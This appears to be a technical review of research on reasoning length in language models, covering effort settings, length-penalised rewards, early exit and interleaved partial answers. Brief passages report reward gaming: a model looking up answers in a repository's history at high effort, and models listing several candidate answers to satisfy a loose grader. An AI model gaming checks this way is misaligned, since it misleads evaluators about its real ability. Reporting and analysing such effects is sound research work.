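Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, avoided that weakness by imposing token limits on a 32-billion-parameter R1-distilled model. On 60 AIME problems, reported accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. Their counts of how often answers changed can't be correct as described. From 8,000 tokens onwards they list 61 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of 18 problems out of 60, yet reported accuracy rises by about a point over the same range. So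 the paper is weak evidence for how often harmful overthinking occurs.

### Tasks on which accuracy falls

Researchers call it inverse scaling when accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to provoke it. In the simplest, where the answer is always 2, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or code, and asks how many fruits there are.

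The experiments varied reasoning length in two ways. One set-up gave the model a reasoning budget, and the other let it reason freely five times per question and ranked the outputs by length. With irrelevant mathematics in the prompt, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both set-ups as its reasoning grew longer. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions when its outputs were ranked by length, but showed no such drop when the budget was set. R1 may therefore have written more because it was already distracted. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and with irrelevant code in the prompt its accuracy improved as its budget grew.

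In a more realistic task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Including examples with known grades in the prompt largely corrected this. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned, so the results show specific situations to watch for rather than a general trend.

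*Lost in the Noise* (2026) added misleading material to several benchmarks and found that longer outputs were less accurate for every model and benchmark tested. Without that material, longer reasoning was associated with higher accuracy on two of the benchmarks. But this comparison also ranks attempts by length, so it can't show how much the extra reasoning itself reduced accuracy.

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) forced small R1-distilled models to keep reasoning by replacing the marker that ends the reasoning with the word "Wait". In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens.

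They suggest that each "Wait" makes the model's answers more varied. In their simplified version, answers lie along a line. The average answer is a distance *d* from the best one, and *s* is the combined spread of the answers and the reward. The expected reward is proportional to

(1 / *s*) × exp(−*d*² / 2*s*²)

This rises until *s* equals *d* and then falls. If a model's answers usually miss the target, a little variety brings some of them closer, but too much scatters them. Ghosal and colleagues go too far in concluding that the early gains only look like better reasoning, because their formula gives credit for near misses, while a mathematics answer is either right or wrong. Repeatedly making a model continue when it would have stopped is also different from letting it reason for longer on a hard problem.

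### Current models at higher effort

Tests with effort settings are closer to the choice that customers face, and some show very large gains. In *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), AI agents measure a material's thermal properties with a simulator that may leave out some of the physics. For each property, they report a range that they are 95% sure contains the true value. The score adds the width of the range to 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, on a logarithmic scale, so lower is better.

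*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests whether models can identify what context-dependent words such as "this" refer to. *CaveBench* (2026) has six-step questions about physical apparatus shown in images. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 visual problems, including counting tasks.

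| Test | Model | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal properties (lower is better) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.77, medium | 0.028, extra high |
| Thermal properties (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 0.037, default | 0.018, maximum |
| Context-dependent words | GPT-5.2 | 15.6%, none | 94.2%, extra high |
| Physical apparatus | OpenAI's Sol | 59.5%, low | 74.0%, high |
| Physical apparatus | Google's Gemini | 15.5%, low | 8.0%, high |
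| Word meanings | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.7%, low | 94.6%, extra high |
| Visual problems | GPT-5.5 | 2.4%, none | 10.6%, extra high |

The thermal results are strong evidence that extra reasoning can improve a difficult investigation, but the Claude 5.5 models needed 13 to 31 times as much reasoning to achieve them. Older and open-weight models gained almost nothing from higher settings on the same tasks.

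Accuracy had little room to improve on word meanings but plenty on the visual problems. Even there, longer reasoning gained GPT-5.5 only eight points at nearly 100 times the cost, and gained Claude Fable 5 nothing at 31 times the cost. If a model misreads an image, reasoning longer from that misreading may not help.

The highest effort setting isn't always the best. On context-dependent words, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse at maximum effort than at high, and two Gemini models also did worse as effort rose. Training may explain some of the differences between models. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the method used after initial training determines how long a model can reason before it loses coherence.

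A model can solve more tasks overall at a higher effort setting and still fail some that it solved at a lower one. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks. On 89 tasks in a computer terminal, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at extra high effort that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved. All eight models failed some terminal tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest. However, each model tried each task only once per setting, and in repeated runs such losses were about as common as chance would produce, so they don't show that high effort makes particular tasks harder.

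A model's score can also rise without better reasoning, for example if it looks up the answer more often. In one set of software repair tasks, the project's history contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

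### When time runs out

These comparisons let the model finish reasoning. With a deadline, the best setting can change, because a model that would eventually have answered correctly may still be reasoning when time runs out. Carlon and colleagues stopped models after a fixed number of reasoning tokens and took the best answer available at that point.

On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens of reasoning, 70.8% after 2,048, 76.6% after 8,192 and 76.8% with the full chains. At 50 tokens per second, the three token limits correspond to about 10, 41 and 164 seconds. Accuracy therefore rose by almost 11 points between 10 and 41 seconds, and by about six over the next two minutes.

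Carlon and colleagues also tested effort settings on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models from OpenAI. They let a low- or medium-effort run finish, then cut off a high-effort run on the same question at the same length. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. Part of this gap comes from the design of the comparison, since only the lower-effort runs were allowed to finish.

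At a fixed limit of 512 tokens, low and medium effort still scored 2.8 to 19.0 points higher than high effort. Most of that lead came from questions on which the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run hadn't. When neither had finished, the differences were small and favored neither consistently. This suggests that lower effort led mainly because it more often reached an answer within the limit, not because it generally reasoned better in the first 512 tokens. High effort could be more accurate if it had enough tokens to finish.

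Prompt instructions can also improve accuracy when reasoning is stopped early. When Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to be concise and prioritize an early usable answer, its accuracy at 512 tokens rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from finishing sooner, but accuracy also rose by 2.7 points on questions the model had not finished either with or without the instruction. At 2,048 tokens, the benefit was too small to distinguish from zero. A different prompt that announced a token limit shortened the reasoning by 12–17% but did not consistently improve accuracy at the same stopping point.

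Early answers can be overconfident. In the gpt-oss tests, 20.9% to 36.0% of the finished lower-effort answers gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000. For high-effort runs cut at the same length, the share was 0.2% to 11.7%. Lower effort is therefore a better choice under a tight deadline if only the chosen answer matters, but riskier if another system relies on the model's stated probabilities.

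## Shortening the reasoning without changing the format

Developers can make long reasoning faster and cheaper by shortening the chain while keeping the think-then-answer format. An interleaved format should therefore be compared with a shortened chain, not a full-length one. Developers can ask the model to be brief, train it to write less, cut off its reasoning from outside, or let it decide how much reasoning a question needs. Shortening the chain does not necessarily make it more faithful.

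### Asking the model to be brief

In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave models a few handwritten examples and told them to think step by step using at most five words per step, though nothing enforced this limit. In one problem, Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some away and has 12 left. An ordinary chain of thought retells the story in six numbered steps, while the draft is just "20 − x = 12; x = 20 − 12 = 8".

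| Test | Model | Ordinary chain | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, with examples | GPT-4o | 95.4%, 205 tokens | 91.1%, 44 tokens |
| GSM8K, with examples | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8%, 190 tokens | 91.4%, 40 tokens |
| Questions about sports | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.2%, 189 tokens | 97.3%, 14 tokens |
| GSM8K, no examples | GPT-4o | 94.8%, 278 tokens | 84.4%, 76 tokens |
| GSM8K, no examples | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.4%, 249 tokens | 65.5%, 74 tokens |
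| GSM8K, small model | Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7%, 195 tokens | 52.5%, 98 tokens |

The paper's best-known figure, that drafts need as little as 7.6% of the tokens, comes from the sports questions. On GSM8K with examples in the prompt, drafts used 79% fewer tokens but roughly doubled the error rate. Without examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drafts scored only 3.6 points higher than answers with no reasoning at all. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because models have seen little text in this style. Response times fell less reliably than token counts. GPT-4o's average dropped from 4.2 seconds to 1.0, but Claude's dropped only from 3.1 to 1.6.

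Another approach is to set a token budget for each question. According to the 2026 survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, one such method cuts about two thirds of the tokens with small losses in accuracy, but too tight a budget can be counterproductive. Xu and colleagues add that models often write far more than an unrealistic budget allows, and that estimating the budget takes an extra call to the model.

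All of these models date from 2024, and none was specially trained to reason at length. Instructions may save less on models that were, as when Carlon and colleagues saved 12–17% by announcing a token limit.

### Rewarding shorter reasoning

An outcome reward ignores length, so developers can add a length term to it. In the simplest version, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 − γ × length, where γ is a small number, and a wrong answer receives 0.

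Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. They added "Think for *N* tokens" to each training question, with *N* between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

*r* = *c* − α × |*N* − *n*|

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the number of tokens the model wrote, and α is 0.0003. A variant called L1-Max treats *N* as a ceiling:

*r* = *c* × clip(α × (*N* − *n*) + 0.5)

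The clip function sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a hard length limit, giving a reward of 1 if the correct answer appears within the limit and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly twice, once in 1,500 tokens and once in 3,000. The L1 target is 1,000 tokens, and the ThinkPrune limit is 2,000.

| Reward | 1,500-token output | 3,000-token output |
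|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 1 | 1 |
| L1, exact length | 1 − 0.0003 × 500 = 0.85 | 1 − 0.0003 × 2,000 = 0.40 |
| L1-Max, with the same α | 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 | 0.5 − 0.60, clipped to 0 |
| ThinkPrune | 1 | 0 |

With the outcome reward, both outputs earn the group's average reward, so their advantage is zero and training favors neither. The three length-sensitive rewards favor the shorter output. If the group contained only these two outputs, the shorter would have an advantage of +1 and the longer −1 under all three, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between their rewards.

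A length term can also reward the wrong behavior. Under L1's exact-length formula, a wrong answer of exactly the requested length scores 0, while a correct answer that misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens scores below 0. If the target is 100 tokens and the problem takes 3,600 to solve, guessing in 100 tokens scores higher than solving it. The formula also encourages padding, since a correct 500-token answer scores only 0.25 when the target is 3,000. L1-Max removes the incentive to pad and never scores a wrong answer above a correct one.

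Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose average output length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics but off by 20–40% on unfamiliar kinds of task. The exact-length version scored about one point below a model trained without length control under the same 4,000-token limit, and L1-Max matched that model. Naver later used both rewards to train a larger model, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025).

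Relative to length, words that signal self-correction and verification were also about half as common in L1's 512-token outputs as in its 4,096-token ones. This reduction in checking may be a real loss, given Wang and Reid's evidence that checking is the most useful part of the extra text.

Hou and colleagues lowered their limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. Across four mathematics benchmarks, the average output of R1-Distill-1.5B fell from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 56.8% to 57.4%. QwQ-32B's output fell from 8,763 tokens to 4,494, but its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.4%, with a larger drop on AIME, from 78.8% to 72.5%.

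The small model probably gained accuracy because it had learned only by imitating R1's chains. Reinforcement learning tends to help such a model, which can hide the accuracy lost by shortening its reasoning. When Hou and colleagues started from a version that had already had reinforcement learning, accuracy fell by 2.5 points. The losses of two to three points are therefore a better guide to how much accuracy a fully trained model loses when its reasoning is shortened.

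### Shorter reasoning without a length term

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, shortened chains without putting length in the reward. Their search method, SAGE, builds a chain one step at a time. With two partial chains, the model writes four possible next steps for each, which makes eight candidates. SAGE keeps the two with the highest average log-probability per token:

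Φ = (1 / *k*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₖ)

Here *k* is the number of tokens so far and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i*. The search stops when a chain ends with the model's end-of-reasoning marker.

On 100 MATH-500 problems, an earlier version of SAGE that searched token by token raised R1-Distill-7B's accuracy from 84% to 92% and cut its average output from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models implicitly know when to stop. A more modest reading is that a model's most probable chains tend to be shorter and more often correct. The search also takes a lot of computation, since SAGE discards six of every eight steps it generates.

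SAGE-RL runs the search only during training, so the trained model answers normally without it. For each training question, two of the eight outputs come from the search and six from ordinary sampling, and the reward depends only on correctness. The search outputs are right more often, so training makes their style more likely. According to The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution*, models trained this way used 44.1% fewer tokens and scored 2.1% higher on average.

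The paper also reports what the same reinforcement learning did without SAGE, which makes it possible to separate the two effects:

| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | SAGE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B, MATH-500 | 91.6%, 3,871 tokens | 92.0%, 3,219 tokens | 93.0%, 2,141 tokens |
| R1-Distill-7B, AIME 2024 | 51.9%, 11,305 tokens | 52.5%, 8,424 tokens | 55.3%, 6,422 tokens |
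| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 94.4%, 5,640 tokens | 93.6%, 4,470 tokens | 95.0%, 3,015 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.3%, 18,342 tokens | 66.6%, 13,981 tokens | 66.6%, 10,052 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, OlympiadBench | 46.6%, 11,707 tokens | 45.1%, 7,512 tokens | 45.4%, 5,972 tokens |

In these rows, ordinary reinforcement learning alone achieved between 38% and 73% of the total reduction in output length. SAGE shortened the output further in every case without lowering accuracy relative to ordinary training. But Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the four models tested, was slightly less accurate after training than before on the two harder tests. As with ThinkPrune, models distilled from R1 showed the clearest gains in accuracy.

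### When training for brevity collapses

Training for brevity can also sharply reduce a model's accuracy. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B a bonus of up to 0.3 for short correct answers. In one run, its average output on MATH-500 fell from 5,553 tokens to 2,255 and its accuracy from 88.8% to 84.4%. In a second run with the same reward but a different random seed, output collapsed to 591 tokens and accuracy to 59.6%. Three more runs added a length term for wrong answers, and all three collapsed, with accuracy between 61.8% and 66.2%. In one of them, the added term had only a thirtieth of the bonus's weight.

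Lee and colleagues blame the way the algorithm calculates advantages. When every output in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If a group consists of two wrong outputs, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 1,010, a length penalty gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as a correct and a wrong output would get. The model can then improve its reward by producing shorter wrong outputs.

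The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The formula as printed gives a higher reward to longer wrong answers, which contradicts the explanation, though this may be a sign error. One of the two runs without the extra term also collapsed, so the three collapses with it don't establish that the term was responsible. L1's exact-length reward also applies to wrong answers, and that training worked, perhaps because the reward pulls the model towards a requested length rather than towards zero.

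Lee and colleagues reduce the bonus whenever accuracy drops, to prevent collapse. This cut token use on MATH-500 by 62% with accuracy close to the original. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) addresses under-thinking, where a model stops too soon on a hard problem. It multiplies the length penalty on correct answers by *s*^γ, where *s* is the share of attempts that solved the problem. If γ is 1 and 2 of 16 attempts succeed, the penalty is an eighth of its full strength.

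### Stopping the model from outside

Early exit, which needs no training, uses software to monitor the reasoning and end it when the answer seems settled. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes a method called DEER, which prompts the model for a trial answer at points where its reasoning changes direction, often marked by "Wait". DEER then averages the probability of the most likely token at each position in the trial answer. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.90 averages 0.94, so the reasoning stops.

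DynaSoR, described in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), instead stops the reasoning when the model's successive answers agree. At regular intervals, for example every 64 tokens, it interrupts the model with a sentence saying that the model has suddenly found the answer. It records what the model writes next, deletes the interruption and lets the reasoning resume. The reasoning ends once enough of the most recent answers match the latest one, not counting answers that contain words such as "wait" or "hmm". On R1-distilled models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this saved 11–29% of tokens at the same accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

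Agreement can be misleading, because a model made to answer before it finishes reasoning may repeat the same placeholder. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tested 3,520 versions of the agreement rule and concludes that agreement isn't a safe reason to stop. Such rules mostly removed reasoning that would have corrected the answer. DEER passed the same tests, saving 28% while losing as little as 0.3 points.

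According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, so as well as high confidence, DEER requires the model to write its own end-of-reasoning marker after the trial answer. On MATH-500, using only that marker gave higher accuracy than using only confidence.

A third approach reads the model's internal state. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), this cut reasoning tokens by 39% and kept 89% of the original accuracy. That loss is substantial, since a model that scored 80% with full reasoning would score about 71%.

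An elaborate stopping rule also needs to outperform a simple token limit to be worth using, since every interruption uses tokens. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) compared a learned stopping rule with a fixed budget on two workloads, and the learned rule saved more on only one.

### When reasoning continues inside the answer

Early exit often works by inserting the marker that a model normally writes when it finishes reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that models sometimes keep reasoning in the space meant for the answer, write a second end marker and only then answer. They call this spurious termination. It never happened when they let the models finish reasoning.

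The table gives averages over five benchmarks. The savings are calculated from the paper's average token counts, and "all tokens" includes the answer.

| Model | Method | Outputs with a second end marker | Reasoning tokens saved | All tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DEER | 2.2% | 26% | 19% | 51.7% → 42.5% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DynaSoR | 2.5% | 48% | 36% | 51.7% → 43.2% |
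| Qwen3-14B | DEER | 1.3% | 32% | 26% | 83.5% → 82.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | DynaSoR | 2.8% | 64% | 40% | 83.5% → 73.3% |
| R1-Distill-14B | DEER | 16.3% | 22% | 4% | 76.9% → 73.3% |
| R1-Distill-14B | DynaSoR | 28.4% | 45% | 14% | 76.9% → 74.0% |
| QwQ-32B | DEER | 33.9% | 44% | 9% | 83.1% → 83.2% |
| QwQ-32B | DynaSoR | 22.8% | 57% | 25% | 83.1% → 84.2% |

With DEER, QwQ-32B uses 44% fewer reasoning tokens, but its answers are longer, so the total falls by only 9%. At 50 tokens per second, visible text would start after about 54 seconds instead of 97, but the output would finish after 100 seconds instead of 110. If the model is still reasoning in the visible text, the early part of that text isn't an answer.

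The model resumes reasoning more often when an early exit removes more of it. For R1-Distill-14B with DEER on MATH-500, second markers were rare when the exit removed less than a fifth of the chain, but appeared in about 40% of outputs when it removed more than nine tenths. Across the five benchmarks, the extra text was also longer when the exit had removed more. This text contained words like "Wait", which hardly ever appeared after the second marker. It seems to replace the reasoning that the exit removed.

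Counting second markers understates the problem. Qwen3-14B with DynaSoR wrote a second marker in only 2.8% of outputs, but its average answer grew from 822 tokens to 1,786. Any claimed saving should therefore be based on the tokens in the whole output, including the answer and any trial answers.

Koh and colleagues reduced spurious termination by increasing the model's attention to the inserted marker. For R1-Distill-14B with DEER, the rate fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and overall accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%. But among the MATH-500 outputs that had continued reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, so some of the extra reasoning had been useful.

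A simpler fix was to insert a phrase leading into the answer just before the marker. This cut the rate to 0.1% and the average answer from 1,252 tokens to 444, with accuracy at 74.6%. The saving across all tokens rose from 4% to 21%. Preventing the model from writing a second marker lengthened answers to 2,189 tokens and lowered accuracy to 69.4%.

### Letting the model decide how much to reason

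Customers of commercial models mostly control reasoning through effort settings. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes five levels, from low to max, which affect how often and how deeply Claude reasons. Medium is the default for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and high is the default for most other models. At every level, the model decides for each request whether to reason, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. At low effort it skips reasoning on simple tasks, and even at max it may skip reasoning when it only has to process a tool's result. An earlier version of the guide, with examples for Claude Opus 4.8, stated that Claude always reasons at the two highest levels.

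OpenAI's and Google's models have effort settings too, and the tests described earlier suggest that the best level depends on the model and the task.

An effort setting doesn't guarantee a particular number of tokens. Anthropic's customers can set a hard limit, but it covers the reasoning and the answer together, so a tight limit can cut off the answer. Changing the effort level during a conversation also prevents Anthropic from reusing the part of the prompt it has already processed and stored. In the guide's example, switching from medium to low effort makes it reprocess 3,546 stored tokens. Some models accept a change for a single message, which avoids the reprocessing.

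Customers can also add an instruction such as "Answer directly without deliberating," but this doesn't reliably reduce reasoning on Haiku 5.5. The earlier guide recommended lowering the effort level first and warned that steering Claude to reason less may reduce quality.

Software outside the model can instead decide whether a question needs a full chain of reasoning. *DART* (2026) does this by having a model write quick drafts without reasoning and comparing them. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, this cut the average output from 5,382 tokens to 3,475 and the average time from 67.6 seconds to 29.5, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the paper reports 55% fewer reasoning tokens and a 19.6-point gain in accuracy. But the 55% figure doesn't count the tokens used for the drafts, and such a large gain in accuracy suggests that the comparison model performed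 unusually badly.

The main risk is under-thinking, because a hard question can look easy. *The Zero-Step Thinking* describes choosing whether to reason as a harder form of early exit, since there is no reasoning to inspect yet. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, AdaptThink, which trains a model to make this choice, cut R1-Distill-7B's output on MATH-500 by 43% but lowered its accuracy from 91.6% to 88.9%. Skipping reasoning can lower accuracy much more than that. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that turning reasoning on raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by 24.1%, for 4.5 times as many additional tokens. Average accuracy over many easy questions can hide such losses, so developers should separately check accuracy on the hard questions that the model answered without reasoning.

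## Training a model to give partial answers while it reasons

Partial answers can give the reader useful text sooner, even if the chain of reasoning is no shorter. Xie and colleagues, at Apple and Duke University, used reinforcement learning to train small models to write partial answers as they reasoned. These models gave a first answer about 80% earlier in the output than think-then-answer models did, and some were also more accurate. The format alone was enough to make the first answer appear earlier, but accuracy rose only when the researchers added a reward for correct partial answers.

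### The format and its rewards

In this format, hidden reasoning alternates with visible answers:

reasoning 1 → answer 1 → reasoning 2 → answer 2 → … → answer *N*

The last answer, answer *N*, replies to the user's question, and the earlier ones are partial answers. All the text stays in the model's context, so each stretch of reasoning can build on the answers before it. The prompt uses the same tags as R1-Zero's, but its instructions are to keep alternating between reasoning and answers until the model reaches the final answer. They don't set the number of partial answers. A partial answer should settle a self-contained part of the problem, such as one step of a multi-step question or an intermediate calculation.

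Models could follow this prompt before any training, though with some loss of accuracy. During training, they learned to use the tags correctly long before their accuracy levelled off, so the format was easy to learn.

The reward for each output has three parts:

*r* = *r*(format) + *r*(final answer) + *r*(partial answers)

The format part is +1 if the tags open, close and alternate correctly, and −1 if they don't. If the format is correct, the model also gets +2 for a correct final answer, −1.5 for a wrong one, or −2 if the software can't read the answer. The partial answers can add up to 0.5. The think-then-answer models in the comparison earned only the first two parts. (The paper also multiplies those two parts by weights but doesn't give their values, so the sums below take both as 1.)

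A program scores the partial answers against a key, so every training question needs known answers to its intermediate steps. Xie and colleagues took 4,500 training questions from two datasets that have such answers. One consists of knights-and-knaves puzzles with three to five characters. The other is Musique, whose questions require combining facts from several documents.

The program ignores capitals and punctuation but otherwise requires an exact match. When Xie and colleagues tried a looser rule, which accepted any partial answer that contained the right one, the models learned to list many possibilities. For example, if the answer was 42, a model might write that the value could be 41, 42 or 43.

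### When the model earns the extra reward

The model earns the reward for partial answers only if its final answer is correct, its format is valid, and its accuracy on the current batch of training questions is higher than the previous batch's accuracy minus 0.05. Xie and colleagues describe the last condition as evidence that the model is improving, but it also allows a drop of just under five percentage points.

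They also tried giving the reward for partial answers unconditionally. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 41.6% with no reward for partial answers, 39.2% with the unconditional reward and 50.1% with the conditional one. They argue that an unconditional reward can lead the model to produce correct partial answers at the expense of the final one, and makes it harder to tell during training which behavior deserves credit.

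With the paper's reward values, the model is unlikely to learn to sacrifice a correct final answer for better partial answers, because a correct final answer scores 3.5 more than a wrong one and the partial answers are worth at most 0.5. Problems are more likely on questions that the model almost always gets wrong. When all its outputs get the same score for the final answer, the partial answers determine which outputs training favors. Training can then reinforce a whole output that begins well and ends badly, including its faulty last step.

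The drop from 41.6% to 39.2% is small enough to be chance, since the five test sets total only about 1,100 questions and the paper gives one score per method. The 10.9-point gap between the unconditional and conditional rewards is much better evidence that the conditions help.

### The reward for a three-step question

Take the question about the population of the city where the composer of *The Magic Flute* died, and suppose that the key gives 1.9 million as the final answer. The key also has two partial answers, Mozart and Vienna. In the version of the reward that did best, which Xie and colleagues call time-discounted, a model that gives every partial answer in the key earns the full 0.5. Otherwise it earns

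0.5 × (1 / *G*) × (sum of 1 / *k* over the partial answers it got right)

Here *G* is the number of partial answers in the key, and *k* is the position where the model first gave the correct one. Since *G* is 2, naming Mozart first and leaving out Vienna earns 0.5 × ½ × 1 = 0.25.

| Visible answers, in order | Reward for partial answers | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mozart, Vienna, 1.9 million | 0.5 | 3.5 |
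| Mozart, 1.9 million | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| Haydn, Vienna, 1.9 million | 0.125 | 3.125 |
| 1.9 million | 0 | 3 |
| Mozart, Vienna, 1.2 million | 0 | −0.5 |

In the third row, the model wrongly names Haydn as the composer, but he also died in Vienna, so the model still gets the city right. Vienna earns half as much as Mozart in the second row because it is the second partial answer. In the last row, both partial answers are right but earn nothing because the final answer is wrong.

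Xie and colleagues tested two simpler versions of the reward under the same conditions. One rewarded the model only if every partial answer was right, and the other gave equal credit for each correct one. Their average accuracy was 48.9% and 47.8% respectively, compared with 50.1% for the time-discounted version. These differences are too small to show which version is best.

The paper's appendix is inconsistent about whether the key for partial answers also includes the final answer. If it does, the model in the first row has matched only two of three entries and earns 0.5 × ⅓ × (1 + ½) = 0.25. To earn the full 0.5, it would have to give the population both as a partial answer and as the final one. The trained model does something similar in one of the paper's examples, giving Plymouth's rank among British cities as 30th and then repeating "30th" as its final answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge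 that such duplicates aren't ideal but don't connect them to the reward.

### Accuracy and the position of the first answer

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters for up to 2,000 steps. They tested the models on new questions from the two training datasets and on 198 questions from each of three datasets not used in training: GPQA, the hardest level of MATH, and the formal subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The table gives averages over all five datasets. The last column shows how far through the output the first visible answer begins.

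| Model | Training | Accuracy | Position of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Think-then-answer | 42.0% | 87.5% |
| 1.5B | Interleaved | 41.6% | 17.2% |
| 1.5B | Interleaved, with reward for partial answers | 50.1% | 16.9% |
| 7B | Think-then-answer | 70.3% | 90.3% |
| 7B | Interleaved | 70.4% | 16.8% |
| 7B | Interleaved, with reward for partial answers | 74.3% | 16.1% |

Interleaving without the extra reward barely changed accuracy. With the reward, the small model scored 8.1 points higher than it did with think-then-answer, and the larger model scored 4.0 points higher.

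These results come from PPO, a training algorithm that uses a second network to predict the reward. Xie and colleagues also trained the small model with two algorithms that don't need a second network. Interleaving with the extra reward beat think-then-answer by 4.0 points with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, which compares outputs within a group, and by 6.7 points with REINFORCE++. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on PPO, but it varies by task. On MATH, the interleaved model did worse than think-then-answer with PPO and GRPO but better with REINFORCE++.

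Most of the small model's gain came from two datasets. Its accuracy rose from 34.2% to 53.3% on knights and knaves and from 32.8% to 48.9% on GPQA, while the other three scores changed by between −1.0 and +3.5 points. On knights and knaves, the advantage grew with the number of characters, even on puzzles with six to eight, more than any training puzzle had. This makes sense because each deduction in these puzzles relies on the previous one.

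The GPQA result is harder to explain, because training on logic puzzles and document questions brought the small model almost level with the 7B think-then-answer model on graduate-level science. The gain may partly reflect better formatting. Before training, the small model scored 5.1% when it answered directly, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its answers must have been in a form that the exact-match test rejected.

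The 7B model's gains were more even, ranging from 2.0 to 5.6 points across the five datasets. For every method, however, Xie and colleagues reported results from the saved version of the model with the highest test score, which somewhat inflates all the scores.

### Holding the partial answers back

Xie and colleagues tested whether the extra reward would help just as much if the partial answers came at the end. They trained a version of the small model to finish all its reasoning, then write its partial answers, then give the final answer. They compared it with the interleaved model on four datasets, leaving out Musique. The think-then-answer figure below is the average of that model's scores on the same four.

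| Where the partial answers come | Without the extra reward | With the extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| No partial answers (think-then-answer) | 35.7% | not tested |
| After all the reasoning | 31.7% | 33.1% |
| During the reasoning | 34.6% | 44.9% |

The reward added 10.3 points when the partial answers came during the reasoning but only 1.4 when they came after it, so the reward alone can't explain the improvement. A likely reason for the difference is that the model can use early partial answers in its later reasoning. Similarly, in the original chain-of-thought experiments, steps written after the answer didn't help.

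Xie and colleagues conclude that "timely, incremental feedback" is key, but the model receives no feedback while it works, and the experiment doesn't test whether it matters that a user can see the partial answers. A model that wrote "so the composer is Mozart" in its hidden reasoning and earned the same reward for it might improve just as much, but the paper includes no such model. The paper's think-then-answer models never received the extra reward or the answer keys for intermediate steps, so the headline gain combines the effects of the format and of more detailed supervision.

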